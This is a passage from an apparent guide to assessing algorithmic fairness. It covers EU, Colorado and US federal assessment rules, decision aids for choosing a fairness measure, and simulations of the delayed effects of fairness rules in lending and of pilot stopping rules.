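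This can rule out group-specific thresholds, separate models for each group and any model that uses race as a feature. The loss matters because group-specific thresholds and separate models were the methods that worked reliably for Lamba and colleagues. Estimating race instead of recording it does not solve the legal problem. Waller and colleagues explain that the UK's Equality Act also covers people treated less favourably because others perceive them to have a protected characteristic.

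Reweighting and training constraints can use group membership during training and still produce a model that doesn't take it as an input afterwards. They carry less legal risk than separate thresholds, but the law is less settled on models deliberately adjusted with race in mind. They can also backfire, as they did in the graduate admissions test. Collecting better labels, choosing a closer target and accepting rent records are usually the safest remedies legally, because they don't require knowing anyone's group when a decision is made.

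In the EU, even testing needs a legal basis if it uses data that data protection law puts in special categories, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, widened that basis. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems (the companies that supply them) could use such data to detect and correct bias. Now organisations that deploy those systems can too, as can providers and deployers of other AI systems.

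An organisation may process these data only when strictly necessary, and only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must limit access and reuse, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It also must not pass the data to other parties, which could make it difficult to hire an outside auditor. The amendment states that it creates no duty for the newly included organisations to look for bias, so a deployer that does not want to find a disparity can leave the new permission unused.

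### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

None of the general laws on prior assessment specifies which fairness measure an organisation should use. Lending and hiring also have their own rules, including a federal credit rule of April 2026 and New York City's audit law for hiring tools.

The broadest general duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU AI Act. It applies to public bodies and private providers of public services when they deploy most kinds of high-risk system, and to any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk, but a private employer that uses it does not have to carry out the assessment unless it provides public services.

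Before first using the system, the deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

It then notifies the national regulator, using a template that the EU's AI Office must develop, and updates the information when circumstances change. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider.

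Those headings resemble the written description that begins a domain assessment. But Article 27 does not require the deployer to test the accuracy of the labels, find the source of a disparity or compare the system with the current way of making decisions. Consultation is also optional, since *Recital 96* of the EU AI Act says only that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders". Providers must separately examine their training data for bias, but they may know little about how a particular bank or council will use their product.

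None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that introduces a credit model in 2027 might therefore never have to carry out this assessment.

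### Colorado's repeal

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law would have required organisations using high-risk systems to conduct impact assessments and run a risk management programme from June 2026. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB26-189, that removed both duties. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

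Under the new law, an organisation must tell people when automated technology will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one on a job, a loan or insurance. If the decision goes against them, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it. They can then correct inaccurate data and request a review by a person with authority to change the result, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

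These rights could have helped the Dutch parents who were unable to correct the data used against them. They are much less useful for finding a disparity between groups, because each applicant sees only one decision. Someone whose data are accurate may be unable to tell that the target variable disadvantages everyone like them.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that many firms will test their systems anyway. The law divides liability for discrimination between developers and users according to fault, and they cannot shift it by contract, so evidence of careful testing could help in court. Other laws, including Colorado's privacy act, may still require an assessment.

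### US federal agencies

The rule closest to a full domain assessment applies only to the federal government. In an April 2025 memo, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to test any "high-impact" AI and complete an impact assessment before using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain listed uses are high-impact, including pretrial release, federal loans and federal employment.

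The assessment has to compare the expected benefits with the agency's existing process and explain why the data suit the purpose. It also has to consider how using the AI, and not using it, would affect civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The memo does not require an outside reviewer or a comparison of error rates between groups. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, though the agency normally has to publish a summary of the reasons.

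The definition of high-impact also lets agencies avoid the requirements by reclassifying their systems. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring high-impact AI into compliance or stop using it. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs completed the required entries for 90 systems, while the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified some of theirs as not high-impact. The reclassified systems included office assistants and records software, so some of the changes may have been reasonable. The Justice Department was among the agencies that had published no update.

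In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the evidence and the logic provides the real basis for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that a tool's summaries and recommendations can still strongly influence who gets the job. An agency should therefore have to show that its reviews are independent before it skips the assessment.

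### Voluntary standards

Two standards offer more detailed guidance, and an organisation can adopt them wherever it operates. ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025), from the international standards bodies, explains how to assess the effects of AI systems on individuals and societies. It covers when to do an assessment, who is responsible and who approves the result. The documentation includes intended and unintended uses, data quality, the setting, the people affected, and likely benefits and harms, and an annex provides a template. Each organisation sets its own thresholds for sensitive uses. The standard's table of contents has no heading on choosing a fairness measure or diagnosing a disparity.

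IEEE 7003-2024, a free standard from the engineering association IEEE (2025), deals specifically with algorithmic bias. It includes criteria for choosing the data used to check for bias, and guidelines for stating the uses for which a developer has designed and validated an algorithm. If a developer follows those guidelines, a county can see whether a tool was tested on defendants like its own, which makes the portability trap easier to avoid. The standard also suggests ways to keep users from misreading results, for example from mistaking a correlation for a cause. The published summary is about building and describing algorithms, so a team would still need another way to decide whether to use one at all.

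## Choosing a fairness measure and a method to match

By now an assessor should know what the decision does to people, how far to trust the labels, where the disparity comes from and whether the law lets group membership affect a decision. These findings rule out many measures and methods. If the labels are unreliable, so is every error rate calculated from them. A lender that does not know its applicants' race cannot set a separate threshold for each race. The remaining choice depends largely on what happens to the people the model selects.

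### One model with two uses

Suppose a model predicts who will be arrested within a year and flags some of the 1,000 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 300 | 200 |
| Flagged, with the outcome | 180 | 100 |
| Flagged, without the outcome | 60 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 50% |
| False discovery rate (share of flags that are wrong) | 25% | 37.5% |
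| False omission rate (share of unflagged people with the outcome) | 15.8% | 11.9% |

If a flag brings detention, people who would not have been arrested have the strongest complaint. The model flags 60 of the 700 such people in group A and 60 of the 800 in group B, or 8.6% and 7.5%. If a flag brings a place on a support programme, people who needed support and did not get it lose out. The programme reaches 60% of those in need in group A and 50% in group B. So the same model is slightly worse for group A when used for detention and clearly worse for group B when used for support. The gap in false positives may be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 4 percentage points. The interval for the gap in support runs from about 1 to 19 points.

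The disparity is reversed for other error rates. Detentions in group B are more likely to be mistaken (37.5% against 25%), and people from group A who get no support are more likely to have needed it (15.8% against 11.9%). Both groups have 60 mistaken detentions per 1,000 members. Each rate divides the errors by a different number of people, so a team should decide whose risk it wants to measure before it sees the results. For detention, the false positive rate is a sensible starting point because it measures how likely the policy is to detain someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

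### Three decision aids

Several researchers have tried to turn this choice into a series of questions. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes an audit tool from the University of Chicago. Data scientists and policymakers who tried it before its release complained that it had too many measures and no guidance on which suited their problem. The team therefore worked with policymakers on the Fairness Tree, the chart that Lamba and colleagues later used. For error rates, the central question is whether the intervention is punitive or assistive. If it is punitive, users compare false discovery rates, false positive rates or both; if it is assistive, they compare false omission rates, false negative rates or both. As the example shows, the two rates in each pair can give different answers about which group is worse off.

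Aequitas can treat any ratio between two groups' error rates as acceptable if it falls between 0.8 and 1.25. In the support programme, group B's false negative rate is 1.25 times group A's, so it just passes, although B gets clearly less help. The ratio of false omission rates fails, and by that measure A appears to be the disadvantaged group. Ferrara adds that fixed cut-offs like these often flag noise in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

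It can be hard to decide even whether an intervention is punitive or assistive. Saleiro and colleagues cite housing inspections as punitive, because landlords may have to pay fines and repair costs. Lamba and colleagues treated the inspections in San Jose as assistive, which they are for the tenants. A team therefore has to say whose interests it is comparing.

Ruf and Detyniecki, who work for the insurer AXA, present a longer decision tree called the Fairness Compass in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021). Their online version lets a team record its reason for each answer.

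| Question | What the answer decides |
|---|---|
| 1. Does a law or policy aim to boost a disadvantaged group? | If so, compare selection rates or numbers |
| 2. Should representation be equal or proportional? | If ten women and two men apply, equal numbers could mean interviewing two of each, and proportional representation could mean five women and one man |
| 3. Should the measure reflect different base rates? | If not, compare selection rates |
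| 4. Is the true outcome available? | If not, avoid measures that use labels |
| 5. Does some factor legitimately explain the gap? | If so, compare people with the same value, such as hours worked when estimating pay |
| 6. Do human judgements bias the labels? | If so, correct the labels or avoid measures that use them |
| 7. Does precision or recall (the true positive rate) matter more? | Precision for most punitive decisions, recall for most helpful ones |
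| 8. Does the model produce a score or a decision? | Compare average scores or calibration for scores, and error rates for decisions |
| 9. Which errors matter most? | Compare false positives, false negatives or both |

The fourth question alone can reverse the result for detention. Ruf and Detyniecki point out that true reoffending is hard to observe because a new offence may never come to light. A team that accepts this compares selection rates and finds group A worse off, because the model flags 24% of group A and 16% of group B. A team that considers arrest a good enough label goes on to the seventh question, chooses precision and finds group B worse off. That team can arrive at false positive rates only by answering "recall" instead, which is an odd way to describe a concern about wrongful detention.

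The guide by Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), *Machine learning fairness notions*, uses 13 criteria. Its diagram marks some measures as recommended, some as unsuitable and some as ruled out. These are the main questions:

- Does the complaint concern disparate treatment? If so, use a causal measure such as counterfactual fairness, because the issue is whether the characteristic affected the decision.
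- Could someone be disguising deliberate discrimination, or does the harm fall on people with a combination of characteristics? Individual measures are then safer, since group averages can hide both.
- Does a regulation or internal policy set a standard for equality? Use demographic parity.
- Are the labels reliable? If not, use demographic parity. If so, choose between precision and recall, and between false positives and false negatives.
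- Will the threshold move? A lender may raise or lower it with the economy, so the guide recommends calibration, which does not depend on one cut-off.

The question about regulation relies on a doubtful reading of US law. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a difference in selection rates above 20% as illegal under official guidelines, but failing the four-fifths rule only begins an inquiry. An employer that followed this branch could adopt demographic parity by mistaking a screening test for a legal standard.

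The guides also recommend different measures for lending. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest equal recall, so that creditworthy applicants from every group have the same chance of a loan. Makhlouf and colleagues agree that recall matters more for fairness, but recommend predictive parity because a lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. That is a reason to collect the missing evidence, for instance by approving a small random sample of applicants, but it does not necessarily justify settling for predictive parity, the measure that is easy to calculate.

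### What the aids assume

Makhlouf and colleagues write that checking their criteria does not usually require expertise in the problem domain, but they also say that identifying the sources of bias requires a deep understanding of the application and that finding proxies requires domain expertise. They warn that the diagram can mislead anyone who follows it too rigidly, and that the choice between precision and recall is often hard to settle. *Explaining how your AI system is fair* (2021), a position paper linked to the Compass, avoids the problem by assuming a commonly accepted decision tree, though none exists.

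Reasonable answers to the Compass's questions can also lead to a harmful measure. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) considers a bank that wants to improve a disadvantaged group's access to credit. The bank answers yes to the question about policy and arrives at demographic parity. It may then offer the group more loans that its members cannot afford, and the defaults leave them poorer. Had the bank answered no, and later said that false positives mattered most, it would have arrived at equal false positive rates. Among people who will not repay, it would then approve the same share in each group, which Buijsman thinks would prevent the harm.

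Buijsman's alternative draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that economic inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. A team would identify the most vulnerable group and prioritize the measure with the greatest effect on it. This gives the team a moral reason for its choice, which a decision tree does not, but the team still has to work out what the effects would be.

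The aids are most useful for recording reasons and exposing disagreements. A team can go through one several times, each time changing an answer it is unsure of. If the recommended measure changes, the team has found a question that needs more evidence or a decision from someone with authority.

### Whether to take the labels as given

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell drew a distinction that clarifies the questions about base rates and labels. They call a fairness measure "bias-preserving" if a model that reproduced every label exactly would always satisfy it, and "bias-transforming" if such a model could fail it.

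In the arrest example, a model that reproduced the labels would flag 300 people in group A and 200 in group B. It would satisfy equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity because it would make no errors when judged against those labels. If police arrest members of group A for offences that they overlook in group B, the resulting gap would not count as an error under any of these measures. Demographic parity would fail, at 30% against 20%, and someone would have to justify or change the difference. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that EU non-discrimination law aims to correct existing disadvantage as well as to ensure consistent treatment, so an organisation should be ready to justify using a bias-preserving measure.

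A bias-transforming measure does not repair the labels, however. Demographic parity changes how many people the model selects from each group, but which people it selects still depends on the doubtful labels. Matching the selection rates exactly also removes the whole difference between groups, though only part of it may come from biased records.

A team can instead calculate how much the errors could matter. Suppose that 100 more people in group B needed support but had no recorded arrest. If the model flagged none of them, the programme reached 100 of the 300 people in need, or 33%. If all 60 of group B's apparent false positives were among those 100 people, it reached 160 of 300, or 53%. Both figures are below group A's 60%, so if group A's labels are sound, the programme reached a smaller share of the people in need in group B in either case.

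### Parity or consequences

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues argue that a team should judge a decision rule by its effects on people, and that parity is at most a rough guide to good effects. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who include Goel, make this case with their diabetes risk model. Testing everyone with a risk above 1.5% misses 1.7% of white patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients who do. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both miss rates to 0.7%. But these thresholds would harm some patients in both groups, and so would equalising screening rates.

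The gap arises because a larger share of white patients with diabetes have low estimated risks, even though the rule treats everyone at the same risk alike. A group's error rate depends on the risks of all its members, including those far from the threshold, so unequal error rates do not prove that the threshold is unfair to anyone. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality.

This argument is very strong for diabetes tests, because the same patient bears the burdens of the test and gets the benefit. In detention decisions, the defendant bears the burden while the public gets the benefit, so people can reasonably disagree about where to set the threshold. A decision-maker may care too little about mistakes that affect an unpopular group. Parity limits how unequally mistakes can be spread across groups, and outsiders can check it without accepting the decision-maker's estimates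 of harm and benefit.

Supporters of parity also object to treating present differences in risk as a neutral starting point. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, summarise the criticism that doing so ignores how unequal schooling, biased hiring and heavier policing help to create those differences. A rule that makes the best decision given today's risks may help to preserve the differences. Some people also value a rule for its own sake. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that someone could oppose using race in medicine because it may encourage belief in inherent racial differences. In their example, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test if race and ethnicity were left out.

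Someone who judges by consequences can still care about how benefits are distributed. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court, where Black residents lived farther away on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to prevent the most missed appearances would keep 730 people out of jail, but only 30% of the rides would go to Black residents. An equal split would keep 710 out of jail. In a poll of 144 people in the US, the equal split was the most popular option, and only 19% chose the option that kept the most people out of jail. The respondents were not defendants, and they could not choose a larger budget, which might have made the trade-off unnecessary.

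A measure that compares benefits and harms instead of decisions can accommodate both views. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) assign a value to each combination of decision and outcome, then compare the groups' averages. For instance, a treatment with severe side effects helps a patient who has the disease and harms one who does not, but demographic parity counts both simply as treated. Someone has to choose the values, but others can then question them. The results also need checking, because under some of these measures the best available trade-off involves selecting the people in a group who are *least* likely to have a good outcome.

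A single threshold is usually easier to defend when risk estimates are sound and the burdens and benefits of a decision fall on the same person. The case for parity is stronger when the labels are disputed or when a policy burdens some people and benefits others.

### Who should choose

A data scientist often chooses the measure, although the choice depends on values as much as statistics. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no AI training to choose a measure for a model that rated loan applicants. Participants first described fairness in their own words. Researchers then explained eight existing measures and helped participants turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could test.

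They produced 47 criteria:

| Kind of criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| An existing measure as it stood | 15 |
| A combination of existing measures | 8 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 |
| A rule about which information the model may use, or how much weight it gets | 18 |

Only 2 of the 15 unaltered measures compared groups by age or gender, and the other 13 used features that the law does not protect, such as type of job. Ten of the rules about information banned certain features. One participant wanted to exclude gender, foreign worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone. Deleting these features might not narrow any gap in approval rates between groups. But the participant may have thought it wrong to judge a borrower by a telephone regardless, and that objection cannot be expressed as a comparison of outcomes.

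The count of six new measures is slightly generous because three of them were the overall false negative rate, a standard measure that the researchers had not shown the participants. Most participants would tolerate a gap of no more than 20%, and some wanted none, but the model's test set of about 200 people was too small to measure small gaps reliably. Luo and colleagues recruited participants with an average age of 31 through a university. Each participant worked alone, so the study does not show how people with conflicting criteria would reach agreement.

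The study shows that asking people to pick from a standard list would miss much of what they care about. An organisation could ask affected people which groups, features and errors concern them, and have an analyst explain which of their demands conflict. The official or manager responsible for the decision should then make the final choice and publish the reasons.

### What weights hide

When people disagree, a team can give each measure a weight and train a model on the total. Rahman and colleagues express eight measures as ratios, where 1 means parity. If R_m is the ratio for measure m and w_m is its weight, training minimises

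prediction loss − λ × Σ w_m R_m,

where λ sets how much fairness counts against accuracy.

They tested this on COMPAS records with two imagined stakeholders. Public safety advocates wanted similar treatment for people with similar records who went on to reoffend, while civil rights organisations wanted similar predictions across groups.

| Weights (public safety : civil rights) | Public safety measure | Civil rights measure |
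|---|---|---|
| Each side's preferred model | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 90 : 10 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 50 : 50 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 10 : 90 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

With equal weights, the public safety side lost 0.13 and the civil rights side lost 0.03, each compared with its own preferred model. Part of the public safety side's loss may come from λ, which was 1 for its preferred model and 3 in the combined runs. Whoever sets λ can therefore influence the result as much as the people who negotiate the weights.

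The figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence about real courts or real negotiations. The researchers assigned the organisations' preferences from published literature without asking any of the organisations. Their models were also about 97% accurate before any fairness adjustment, far more accurate than models in other studies of these records, which suggests that the inputs may have revealed the outcome.

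A weighted total can also let a good result on one measure compensate for a bad result on another. With equal weights, a model that scores 0.95 and 0.65 beats one that scores 0.79 on both, even though one side may consider 0.65 unacceptable. Setting a minimum for every measure avoids this, but there may be no model that meets all the minimums. Luo's participants seemed to prefer minimums. The software let them assign weights, but all eight of their combinations required every part to pass.

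Another approach, by Michele Loi and Markus Christen, scores each model on six moral principles and weights each score by the probability that the principle is true. Buijsman objects that nobody has a principled way to set those probabilities, and that choosing between moral theories may be harder than deciding which error matters more in a particular case.

### Matching the method to the findings

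Once a team has chosen a measure, the findings of the assessment suggest where to start.

| Finding | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The target or the labels are wrong | A better target or better labels, before equalising any error rates |
| The labels are sound and the law allows decisions to use group membership | Group-specific thresholds |
| The law allows group data in training but not in decisions | Reweighting or a training constraint, with a check for harm to subgroups |
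| The organisation does not know who belongs to which group | Changes that need no group data, such as dropping an unnecessary requirement |
| People miss out for a practical reason | Help outside the model, such as rides to court |
| The programme has too few places | More places |
| The remaining gap reflects differences that the organisation can justify | One threshold, with published reasons and regular monitoring |

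Adding places can close a gap without taking any from the better-served group. In the support programme, raising group B's rate from 50% to 60% means reaching 20 more people in need. That would take 32 new places if they were as well targeted as the current ones, but probably more, because the model has already flagged the most likely cases. The programme could also reach parity by levelling down, which would mean dropping 30 people in need from group A.

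If several techniques could serve the chosen measure, their theoretical differences may matter less than they seem to. Wilms and Heitz proved that, for a wide range of measures, the decision rules that best trade off fairness against the decision-maker's goals always apply group-specific thresholds to the true probabilities. This holds whether a team changes the data, the training or the decisions. Consistent with this result, adjusting thresholds matched or beat every other method in Cruz and Hardt's experiments. The proof assumes that rules may differ between groups, which the law may forbid. However, in one of Wilms and Heitz's examples, a model trained for fairness learned different thresholds for each group even though the protected characteristic was not an input.

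The practical differences are larger. In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at LinkedIn, rank methods by how much group data they need. Some methods need none, some need it only for a test sample, which volunteers could supply, some need it for training as well, and the most demanding also need it for every new decision. Hsu and colleagues advise teams to measure what they can achieve at each level before asking for more data. A record of those results would also help an organisation in the EU show that its use of sensitive data was strictly necessary.

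They compared nearly 400 combinations of model and method on ten datasets, with predictive parity as the goal. Predictive parity was hard to achieve without group data. Methods that used group data in training but not in decisions gave a significantly better balance of fairness and performance. A standard model built from decision trees, with no fairness method, was often both fairer and better performing than neural networks with a fairness method, so a team should try a different type of model before adding a complicated correction.

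Where a team intervenes affects how much work the method takes to build and maintain. A team can add thresholds to a finished model without knowing how the model works, test them against the original and remove them if they fail. A training constraint requires access to the training process and may not transfer to another type of model. Changing the data requires the most detailed knowledge of the features, and Hsu and colleagues consider it difficult to repeat across a large company.

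All of these methods need upkeep. Thresholds that equalised true positive rates last year may not do so after the pool of applicants changes, so Lamba and colleagues set theirs from recent data for each new period. Saleiro and colleagues recommend that policymakers audit a model before accepting it and at regular intervals afterwards. An organisation that cannot pay for those checks should prefer a remedy that keeps working without them, such as removing a requirement that did not predict anything useful.

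## Testing the consequences before launch

A team that has chosen a measure and a method usually tests them on past records first. This test can show whether the gap between groups shrinks, but not how the new decisions will affect people. A loan changes the borrower's finances, for example, and an investigation can delay a family's benefits. The team therefore has to estimate these effects, first by simulation, then by running the model on live cases without acting on its output, and finally in a small pilot with stopping rules set in advance.

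### How equal lending can lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of one such consequence. A lender approves everyone above a threshold, borrowers who repay gain credit score, and borrowers who default lose more than they would have gained. Suppose repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

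75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. A loan to anyone less likely to repay will, on average, leave them with a lower score than before.

Suppose group B has 1,000 members, with 200 each at repayment probabilities of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. The lender gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it expects to profit only from people with more than an 80% chance of repaying.

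| Approved in group B | Repayment probability of the last 200 | Change in the group's total score | Lender's profit from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 200 | 90% | +10,500 | +100 |
| Top 400 | 70% | +12,000 | 0 |
| Top 600 | 50% | +4,500 | −300 |
| Top 800 | 30% | −12,000 | −800 |

Without intervention, the lender approves 200 loans. Approving another 200 would help the group a little, but loans beyond those would do more harm than good.

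The effect of a parity rule also depends on the other group. Suppose 80% of group A's members have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 10% chance. The lender maximises its profit under each rule, with these results for group B:

| Rule | If group A has 2,000 members | If group A has 9,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| No parity rule | 200 approved, +10,500 | 200 approved, +10,500 |
| Equal opportunity | 400 approved, +12,000 | 600 approved, +4,500 |
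| Demographic parity | 400 approved, +12,000 | 800 approved, −12,000 |

Group B is the same in both columns. When group A is large, turning away good customers from that group costs the lender too much, so the lender achieves parity by lending to people in group B who will probably default. When group A is smaller, the lender approves fewer people from group A instead.

Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Neither is always the better choice. Equal opportunity does less damage in this example, but when there is a lot of inequality within the disadvantaged group, it can lead the lender to approve fewer people from that group than it would with no rule.

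### What the model assumes

The model covers a single round of decisions. It assumes that people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whatever their group, and that rejection leaves scores unchanged on average. It also assumes that the lender requires a higher chance of repayment than the level at which a loan starts to help the borrower. Here the lender requires 80%, although a loan helps anyone above 67%. This is why a lender with no parity rule never lowers a group's average score in the model. A lender that earned as much from a repaid loan as it lost on a default would approve anyone above 50%, and would harm borrowers between 50% and 67% even without a fairness rule.

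Errors in the scores can strengthen the case for parity. If people in group B with a recorded repayment rate of 50% actually repay 80% of the time, a loan raises their scores by 30 points on average instead of lowering them by 37.5. Liu and colleagues show more generally that when a lender underestimates how often a disadvantaged group repays, it lends to too few of the group's members, and parity rules are less likely to cause harm.

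In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) simulated lending with US credit data on white and Black consumers and followed applicants to their next application. They used the same 75 and 150 points, but also took 50 points off an applicant's score for a rejection. The lender gave fairness a weight between 0 and 1, where fairness meant a lower rejection rate for the worse-off group. Every weight below about 0.19 was a poor choice, because a fairer policy was at least as good for both the lender and the group once scores had changed. Some of the additional borrowers repaid and came back as better customers. At a weight of 0.19, the threshold for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the threshold for white applicants did not change.

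But a lower rejection rate does not always mean better finances. In another simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, scores could only fall, and only after a default. When the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, the defaults lowered those applicants' scores. The lender then correctly rejected them, which made its later decisions more accurate. A team watching only accuracy and rejection rates would have seen nothing wrong. A test of consequences therefore needs to measure directly how people are doing, such as by tracking their debts or their ability to repay.

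### Levelling down

When group A has 2,000 members, demographic parity gives group B 200 more loans and its best possible total score, but the lender also cuts group A's approvals from 1,600 to 800. The 800 additional people it rejects each had a 90% chance of repaying. Together they miss out on 42,000 points, while group B gains 1,500.

That is not quite levelling down, because group B gains something. The lender would level down if it left group B at 200 approvals and cut group A to 400, so that both had a 20% approval rate. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that fairness methods often level down because they aim only for equality, which can be easiest to achieve by making the better-served group worse off. Fazelpour and Lipton note that parity measures are often symmetric, meaning it makes no difference which group is ahead. A symmetric measure improves just as much when the higher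 rate falls as when the lower one rises.

We have no reliable figure for how often levelling down happens in working systems, and the experiments mostly show mixed cases. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighting narrowed the gap by both harming one group and helping the other. Valdrighi and colleagues found a similar mix when they told the lender to close the gap in rejection rates. The threshold for Black applicants fell, while the one for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700.

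Several designs can rule out levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose minimum standards, such as a true positive rate that every group must reach. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, in their model, a lender never lowers any group's approval rate if it tries to help the worst-off group rather than close the gap. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score within a limit on lost profit. In the example, a lender willing to give up 100 in profit would approve the top 400 in group B and leave group A's loans alone, whatever the size of group A. The lender would need good estimates of how repaying and defaulting affect people.

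These designs work less well when the number of places is fixed, because giving one group more places then leaves fewer for another. Protecting approval rates also helps people only if approval is good for them, which it is not for the 200 members of group B with a 30% chance of repaying. A team can at least check for levelling down by reporting each group's results before and after the change, as well as the gap between them.

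### When people respond to the rule

Applicants may also change their behaviour once they know the rule, and failing to anticipate this is an example of the ripple effect trap. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study people who consider how the system will treat them before deciding whether to comply with a requirement. The rule then partly determines the base rate. If the rule can make the groups' base rates equal, equalised odds and predictive parity no longer conflict.

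Their method has two stages. The first equalises error rates, partly by randomising some decisions. The second changes the stakes, such as the size of a fine or a benefit, until the same share of each group complies.

For example, suppose an agency pays a reward to people it classifies as compliant. It correctly classifies 80% of those who comply and mistakenly rewards 20% of those who do not. Complying raises the chance of a reward by 60 percentage points, so a €100 reward makes complying worth €60 on average. If complying costs less than €60 for half of group A but only a fifth of group B, the base rates are 50% and 20%, as in the employer's table. If half of group B could comply for less than €90, offering that group €150 would raise its base rate to 50%. Both groups would then have the same error rates and the same share of correct rewards, but members of group B would receive 50% more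 for the same classification.

Penn and Patty do not recommend unequal stakes, though they note that fines scaled to income already create them. Equal stakes are compatible with equal error rates and predictive parity in some circumstances, but not in general. The result is theoretical and assumes that people's burden of complying stays fixed. It gives a team a reason to ask whether the base rates in its records will still hold after launch, especially if people can find out how the system decides.

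### Simulation, silent running and pilots

A simulation starts with current records. The team applies the proposed rule, updates each person's situation using estimates of the decisions' effects, and applies the rule again to the changed population. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) argues that a measure taken at one decision point misses the feedback from repeated use of a system. However, errors in the estimates can build up over many rounds. Liu and colleagues also warn that over longer periods, economic conditions may matter more than a lender's decisions.

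The team should then vary the estimates it is least sure of. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 100 points instead of 150, approving 800 people in group B would raise the total by 4,000 instead of lowering it by 12,000. The lender would then need better evidence about how much defaults lower scores before it could judge demographic parity.

In silent running, the model scores real cases alongside the current process, but nobody acts on the scores. This can reveal missing data, a sudden rise in the number of people flagged, or applicants who differ from those in the training data. To estimate error rates, investigators need to check a random sample of unflagged cases as well as flagged ones, preferably without knowing which are which. Silent running cannot show whether applicants will change their behaviour or how staff will respond to the scores. Judges, for example, respond to risk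 scores in different ways.

A pilot can test those responses because its scores affect real decisions. Assigning cases at random to the model or the current process makes the comparison fair if each group has enough cases. A pilot also exposes people to harm. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. The organisation should therefore start with decisions it can reverse, and correct mistakes quickly.

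People who have spent years on a project may find reasons to continue after poor results, so they should agree on the stopping rules before seeing any. An agency testing a model that selects benefit applications for investigation might use these:

| Result | Rule |
|---|---|
| Number of investigations | Stop if the model flags over 10% more applications than staff do |
| Accuracy | Stop if a smaller share of the model's flags than of staff's flags is correct |
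| Wrongly flagged people | Pause if the gap between two groups exceeds 5 percentage points and chance is an unlikely explanation |
| Serious harm | Pause immediately if a family loses benefits because of an error that staff cannot correct within a week |

The agency also has to decide in advance how often it will test the accumulating results. Testing them five times at the 5% level gives about a 14% chance of a false alarm, so each test needs a stricter level. The rule on serious harm should apply without waiting for a statistical test.

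A written record should state who approved each stage, what evidence they had, which objections they received and how they answered them. It should also name the person with authority to stop the pilot. Without this record, the team may change its limits after seeing the results, and nobody outside the team will be able to tell.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

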